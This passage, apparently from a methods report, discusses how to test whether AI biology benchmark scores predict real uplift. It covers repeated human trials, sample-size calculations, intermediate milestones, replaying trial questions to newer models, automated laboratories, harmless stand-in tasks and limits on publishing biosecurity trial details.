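Even a well-estimated formula could fail for a new kind of model. Coefficients estimated from data on chatbots may not apply to an agent that can run analyses or control laboratory equipment. The formula also may not account for changes in what a model refuses to answer. Once a benchmark saturates, the predicted uplift stops rising even if newer models are more helpful.

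Coefficients estimated from beginners may also be wrong for scientists, who can catch a model's mistakes, and for the beginners of 2028, who may be more practised with AI than those of 2025. Uplift, the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it, can change even when the model and its users stay the same. It falls if people without AI do better because instructional videos have improved. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite and a regression cannot use it. Predicting the two success rates separately would avoid this last problem.

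The fairest test would be to publish the formula's prediction before a trial and compare it with simpler forecasts. These could include assuming that the last result will repeat, or using experts' forecasts, such as the 7% completion rate that Parry and colleagues obtained for a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. If the formula did no better than these over several trials, the benchmark scores would add nothing to the prediction.

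### What each kind of evidence costs

Human trials are the most direct source of results, but researchers could collect several cheaper kinds of evidence between trials. The costs and speeds in the table are rough estimates, except for the trial's cost, which comes from METR.

| Evidence | Cost | Time to a result | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated laboratory trials | $1.9 million for the 2025 trial | About a year | Whether more people finish |
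| Step-by-step progress | Little, within a trial | Same as the trial | Where people get stuck |
| Trials across levels of expertise | Higher than for beginners | A year or more | Who benefits |
| Old questions put to new models | Low | Days to weeks | Whether the advice has improved |
| Predicting unpublished experiments | Low once records exist | Weeks | Whether a model has foresight |
| Records of routine research | Low | Months | How scientists use AI, and perhaps how much it helps |
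| Automated laboratories | High to build | Weeks to months | Whether a model's designs work |

The difference in cost between trials and benchmarks is smaller than one might expect. METR estimates that the VCT cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench $2.9 million. Developers can rerun a benchmark on every new model, but models tend to outscore the experts within months, after which the benchmark is much less useful for ruling out risk.

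### Repeating the same trial

METR proposes running in-depth trials about every six months. Developers would keep using benchmarks for each release, and the trials would test whether the benchmarks could still be trusted.

Every trial should use the same design, including the tasks, pass marks, time limits and recruitment methods. Even then, a later group of beginners might be more skilled or the laboratory better organised. Researchers could check for this by giving one group in every trial the same older model, such as an open-weight model, which no company can withdraw. If that group did better than the previous trial's group had with the same model, something other than the model must have changed.

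Researchers could also test several models in one trial instead of waiting for new generations. A trial could include a weak model from 2024, a middling one from 2025 and the best one available, giving a benchmark score and a trial result for each. According to METR, most of a trial's costs are fixed, and adding another model is straightforward once researchers have recruited participants. Each model still needs its own group of people.

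The trial's results would support a link if completion rates rose with scores, especially if a formula had predicted those rates in advance. Nearly equal completion rates despite a large gap in scores would be evidence against a link, provided the trial was large enough to detect a difference.

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose that 5% of beginners finish an experiment with an older model and 10% with a newer one. Researchers want 80% power with a two-sided test at the 5% level. In the sample-size formula used for the 2025 trial, the constants become 1.96 and 0.842, so the number of people in each group is

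n ≈ (1.96 + 0.842)² × [0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90] / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 432

A slightly more exact version gives 435, or 870 people in all.

The number depends heavily on the rates, as the table shows.

| Success rates to tell apart | People per group, 80% power | People per group, 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 25% | 50 | 80 |
| 5% and 10% | 435 | 720 |
| 10% and 12% | 3,840 | 6,360 |
| 40% and 58% | 120 | 200 |
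| 40% and 45% | 1,530 | 2,540 |

Vaccaro and colleagues, who want 95% power, give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. A trial about the size of the 2025 one could detect an increase of that size, from 5% to 25%. But checking benchmark scores requires comparing models with each other, and successive models may differ by only a couple of percentage points. Detecting such a small difference would take thousands of participants. This is another reason to compare models with very different scores rather than each model with its predecessor.

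### Measuring progress before the finish

More people reach the middle of an experiment than the end, so researchers can often run a smaller trial if they measure an intermediate outcome. Suppose that 40% of people reach some midpoint with the older model and 58% with the newer one. The odds roughly double, as they do when completion rises from 5% to 10%, but the trial needs only about 120 people per group instead of 435 because the gap in percentage points is larger. If the newer model raised the midpoint rate by only five points, to 45%, the trial would need over 1,500 people per group.

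However, people who reach the midpoint may not finish. Of 100 people with the older model, 40 reach the midpoint and 5 finish, or one in eight of those who reach it. If one in eight of the 58 people who reach the midpoint with the newer model also finished, about 7 would complete the experiment, not 10. If the additional 18 people reached the midpoint only because they relied on the model's reasoning instead of their own, they might all fail later, leaving the completion rate at 5%.

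An intermediate outcome therefore has to measure something necessary for the next stage, and researchers should define it before they see the data. The step that Rodriguez and colleagues recounted in the 2025 trial did not measure something necessary, because people could pass it without a workable plan.

It also matters how far into the work the outcome is measured. Hong and colleagues placed most of their registered milestones late in the work, so they could not distinguish people who had made good early progress from people who had made almost none. A milestone that nearly everyone reached would also reveal little about the differences between people.

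Higher benchmark scores would have some practical meaning if the models that scored best also helped people get furthest through a laboratory task. Before using the midpoint of the task as a substitute for completion, researchers would have to show, across several models, that when more people reach the midpoint, more also finish. If more people reached the midpoint but the number who finished did not rise, the midpoint would be a poor guide to completion, and the benchmark might be predicting only the easy part of the work.

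### Results about superseded models

By the time the 2025 trial's results came out, the models available at its start were at least eight months old, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5.

More frequent trials would shorten the wait but not remove it. If a trial takes two months and the analysis takes six, its results describe models that were current eight months earlier. If a new result appeared every six months, the latest one would always describe models that were current 8 to 14 months earlier.

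Trial results that arrive after newer models are released are still useful for checking a benchmark, because they can be compared with the older model's score. They are less useful if the new models score far above the models tested in trials. If the tested models scored between 30% and 45% on a virology test, a prediction for a model that scores 60% assumes that the next 15 points help people as much as the last 15 did, and the old trials can't check that assumption.

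METR considers the wait tolerable only when misuse in the meantime is unlikely and the developer can tighten the model's safeguards after release. That excludes open-weight models, because people can keep and modify them.

For developers who need constant evidence, METR suggests a "continuous" trial that recruits new people as new models come out. For example, a laboratory that took in ten people a week and kept each for eight weeks would have 80 people at work at any time and about 520 a year. If a new model came out every three months, about 130 people would start between releases, and half of them could use the new model. Each group would be slightly smaller than in 2025, so any single comparison would be weak, but the evidence would build up over several models. Researchers would need to compare people who started in the same weeks, since the laboratory and its participants would change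 over time.

### Trials with students and scientists

A score may predict how much a model helps one kind of user but not another. Researchers could test this by running the same trial with beginners, biology students and trained scientists. Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend varying how much training people have with the model and which tools come with it, because both can change uplift.

Expert trials are harder to run because, according to METR, expert teams are difficult to recruit, success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure, and dual-use work needs closer oversight. METR wants researchers to start piloting these trials now. On routine tasks, most experts would succeed with or without AI, so researchers would have to measure something other than success, such as time taken or the number of failed attempts.

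Comparing how much beginners and experts benefit also takes many more people. A trial just large enough to detect an average benefit would need about four times as many people to detect a difference of the same size between the two groups' benefits. A trial of 870 people would grow to about 3,500.

If higher-scoring models helped every group more, even by different amounts, one benchmark could be used for all the groups with some adjustment. If the scores tracked gains for scientists but not for beginners, developers could still use the scores to plan research tools, but they would be a bad basis for judging what beginners could do.

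### Putting old questions to new models

Researchers who have kept the conversations from a trial can replay them by giving the same questions to newer models and grading the new answers. Replay needs no laboratory or participants, and the questions are in beginners' own words. Rodriguez and colleagues' comparisons between mid-2025 and 2026 models are an early sign of what researchers can learn from a trial's records.

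Replay works best for the first question in a conversation. Suppose a beginner asks which materials to order, the old model recommends the wrong ones, and her next five questions are about how to use them. With a better first answer, she would not have asked those five questions. Giving them to a new model shows whether it can recover a conversation that has gone wrong, but not how the conversation would have gone if the new model had answered from the start. Researchers could have another model play the beginner, but it might write clearer questions than a real beginner would.

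For a fair comparison with the old models, the set should include a random sample of all questions, not only those the old models are known to have got wrong. Somebody has to grade the answers, ideally without knowing which model wrote them. METR mentions how difficult it is to search hundreds of pages for places where models gave wrong advice. The conversations must also stay private, or later models may be trained on them.

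If benchmark scores rose but accuracy on beginners' questions did not, the benchmark would be measuring something that doesn't benefit beginners. If both rose together, replay would support the link from scores to good advice. Only a new trial can test whether good advice leads to finished work. A trial with about 110 people per group could check the earlier estimate that sound plans for everyone might double the success rate in cloning, from 16% to about 32%. If nearly everyone had a sound plan and the rate stayed near 16%, better advice would not be enough to raise it.

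### Predicting experiments that nobody has published

OpenAI's Bio-Probe and Gamow Labs' LabBench already test models on laboratory records the models are unlikely to have seen in training. Reilly and colleagues built the LabBench tasks by searching laboratory archives for recorded decisions, collecting the evidence available when each decision was made, and having biologists check each task.

The main work is getting access to the archives and preparing the records. Once a test exists, researchers can run it on a new model within days, so they could test every release. But small sets of results give imprecise estimates. If each result settles one yes-or-no question, a model's measured accuracy could easily be off by about 20 points with 21 results and about 5 points with 400.

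A benchmark would gain support if models with higher scores also made better predictions about experiments completed after their training ended. This kind of test suits questions about research better than questions about beginners. Higher scores without better predictions would suggest that the models had learned more published biology but had not become better at predicting new results. Even good predictions would not show that the models save scientists time, because the scientists might have made the same choices without them. Testing that would require comparing teams that use the predictions with teams that work without them.

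### Records from working laboratories

Scientists already use AI every day, and records of that use cost little to collect. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) reports on ten biologists who used Claude Science, an AI analysis service, on their own data. The researchers wanted to know how the biologists checked the AI's work and what difficulties they had. The biologists chose their own goals, which made the work more realistic than a fixed task. The researchers attended every session but turned questions about the analysis back to the participants.

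A study like this can show how much scientists need to check AI's work and which of its explanations they read. It cannot measure uplift, because nobody did the same work without the AI. All ten participants already used language models, so they may be more comfortable with AI than most of their colleagues.

Records would provide stronger evidence if early access to a new model were assigned at random. For example, 20 laboratories could agree to adopt a model, with ten of them chosen at random to receive it three months early. Researchers could then compare how many experiments each group finished in those three months and how many it had to repeat. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend funding studies that follow the same users across several generations of models, which would show whether larger gains in score bring larger gains in users' results.

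If the early group did no better after a large increase in scores, that would be evidence against the benchmark as a guide to productivity, at least over three months. But the researchers would need to know what had slowed the laboratories, because a laboratory that spent the whole period waiting for a shared instrument could not have finished sooner with any model.

### Automated laboratories as test sites

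Automated laboratories let researchers test a model's designs without depending on anyone's manual skill. The GPT-5 project at Ginkgo Bioworks produced about 150,000 data points in six months, according to The Decoder. A trial that relied on people to do the lab work could not produce that many.

But several things changed at once, which makes it hard to tell how much the model itself contributed. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the biggest jump in performance came in the third step, when the team gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools and a preprint about the record the team was trying to beat. In the same step, the laboratory switched to a better DNA template and improved its cell extract.

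A laboratory could compare models by keeping such conditions fixed and dividing its experiments among the models. The project tested about 6,000 mixtures per round on average, so three models and an ordinary optimization program could each have had about 1,500 per round.

Even with thousands of mixtures tested, each model has attempted the project only once. A model that starts with a lucky idea can stay ahead for all six rounds. To compare models reliably, the laboratory would have to repeat the whole project several times, preferably with different proteins.

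If the higher-scoring models usually found better mixtures within the same budget, their scores would predict usefulness for this kind of search. If the optimization program did as well as the best model, knowledge of biology would have added little, whatever the models' benchmark scores. Either result would be weak evidence about experiments that take weeks or whose outcomes a machine cannot measure.

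Researchers could also check benchmark answers directly in a laboratory. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests how well models plan molecular cloning, partly with a computer simulation. The paper acknowledges that the simulation cannot capture every variation in materials and handling, and that the test does not measure whether models improve laboratory results. It suggests carrying out the models' plans in future versions.

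Experienced technicians could carry out 100 plans without knowing their scores. This would provide many more pairs of scores and results than a trial, because each plan has its own score. If high-scoring plans worked more often than low-scoring ones, the scoring rule would have some predictive validity. If both worked equally often, the benchmark would need a new scoring rule before anyone used it to predict what people can do. The exercise still wouldn't test whether users can ask for a plan and then carry it out.

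### Harmless tasks as stand-ins

A trial can directly test the tasks that scientists want help with in ordinary research, but to study misuse, researchers have to use a harmless task that requires similar skills and then judge how well it represents the dangerous one.

Vaccaro and colleagues outline a more systematic way to make that judgment. They describe each task with 18 numbers for features such as its complexity, the expertise and time it requires, and the fields it involves. A formula turns two such descriptions into a similarity score. Researchers would then measure uplift on many pairs of tasks and see how similar two tasks must be before uplift on one predicts uplift on the other.

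The details are only illustrative so far. In the paper's main text, a stand-in must explain more than 25% of the variation in results on similar tasks (a correlation of at least 0.5). In the appendix, the recommended minimum correlation is 0.25, which explains only about 6% of the variation. In a worked example, two tasks with a similarity of 0.78 have an 88% chance of passing the test. But the authors assumed the coefficients used to calculate that figure, and with the same coefficients, two tasks with no similarity would have a 68% chance.

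Even if benchmark scores predict usefulness across harmless tasks, nobody can ethically check whether they do so for the dangerous task. A harmless substitute also leaves out obstacles that an attacker would face, such as getting materials without attracting attention, so it may make success look easier than it is. If the substitute is technically harder than the simplest dangerous route, it makes success look harder than it is.

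Safeguards may also lead a model to refuse a dangerous task even if it helps freely with a harmless one. A trial without safety classifiers, like the one in 2025, is better evidence of what models can do than of the help the public will get from them.

### Limits on publication

Details of a trial could also help someone misuse a model, so researchers sometimes withhold them. Hong and colleagues report that an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing the 2025 trial before approving the paper.

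Secrecy makes it harder to link scores to results. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of how much models help people with harmful tasks. Only one released its data. Four did not give the number of participants, so a regression could not account for the precision of their results, and four reported no figure for uplift.

One proposed partial solution is for government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute to keep a secure register of trials. Researchers would record their plans there before collecting data, and independent reviewers could check the methods without making them public. Researchers could also publish the model's name, its benchmark scores, the size of each group and the number of people who succeeded. These figures reveal little about how to do the work, and they are the data needed for a formula that predicts uplift.

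But Rodriguez and colleagues needed the participants' notebooks and conversations for their recount, not just summary figures. Without the recount, anyone predicting the next trial would expect better advice on cloning to make little difference.
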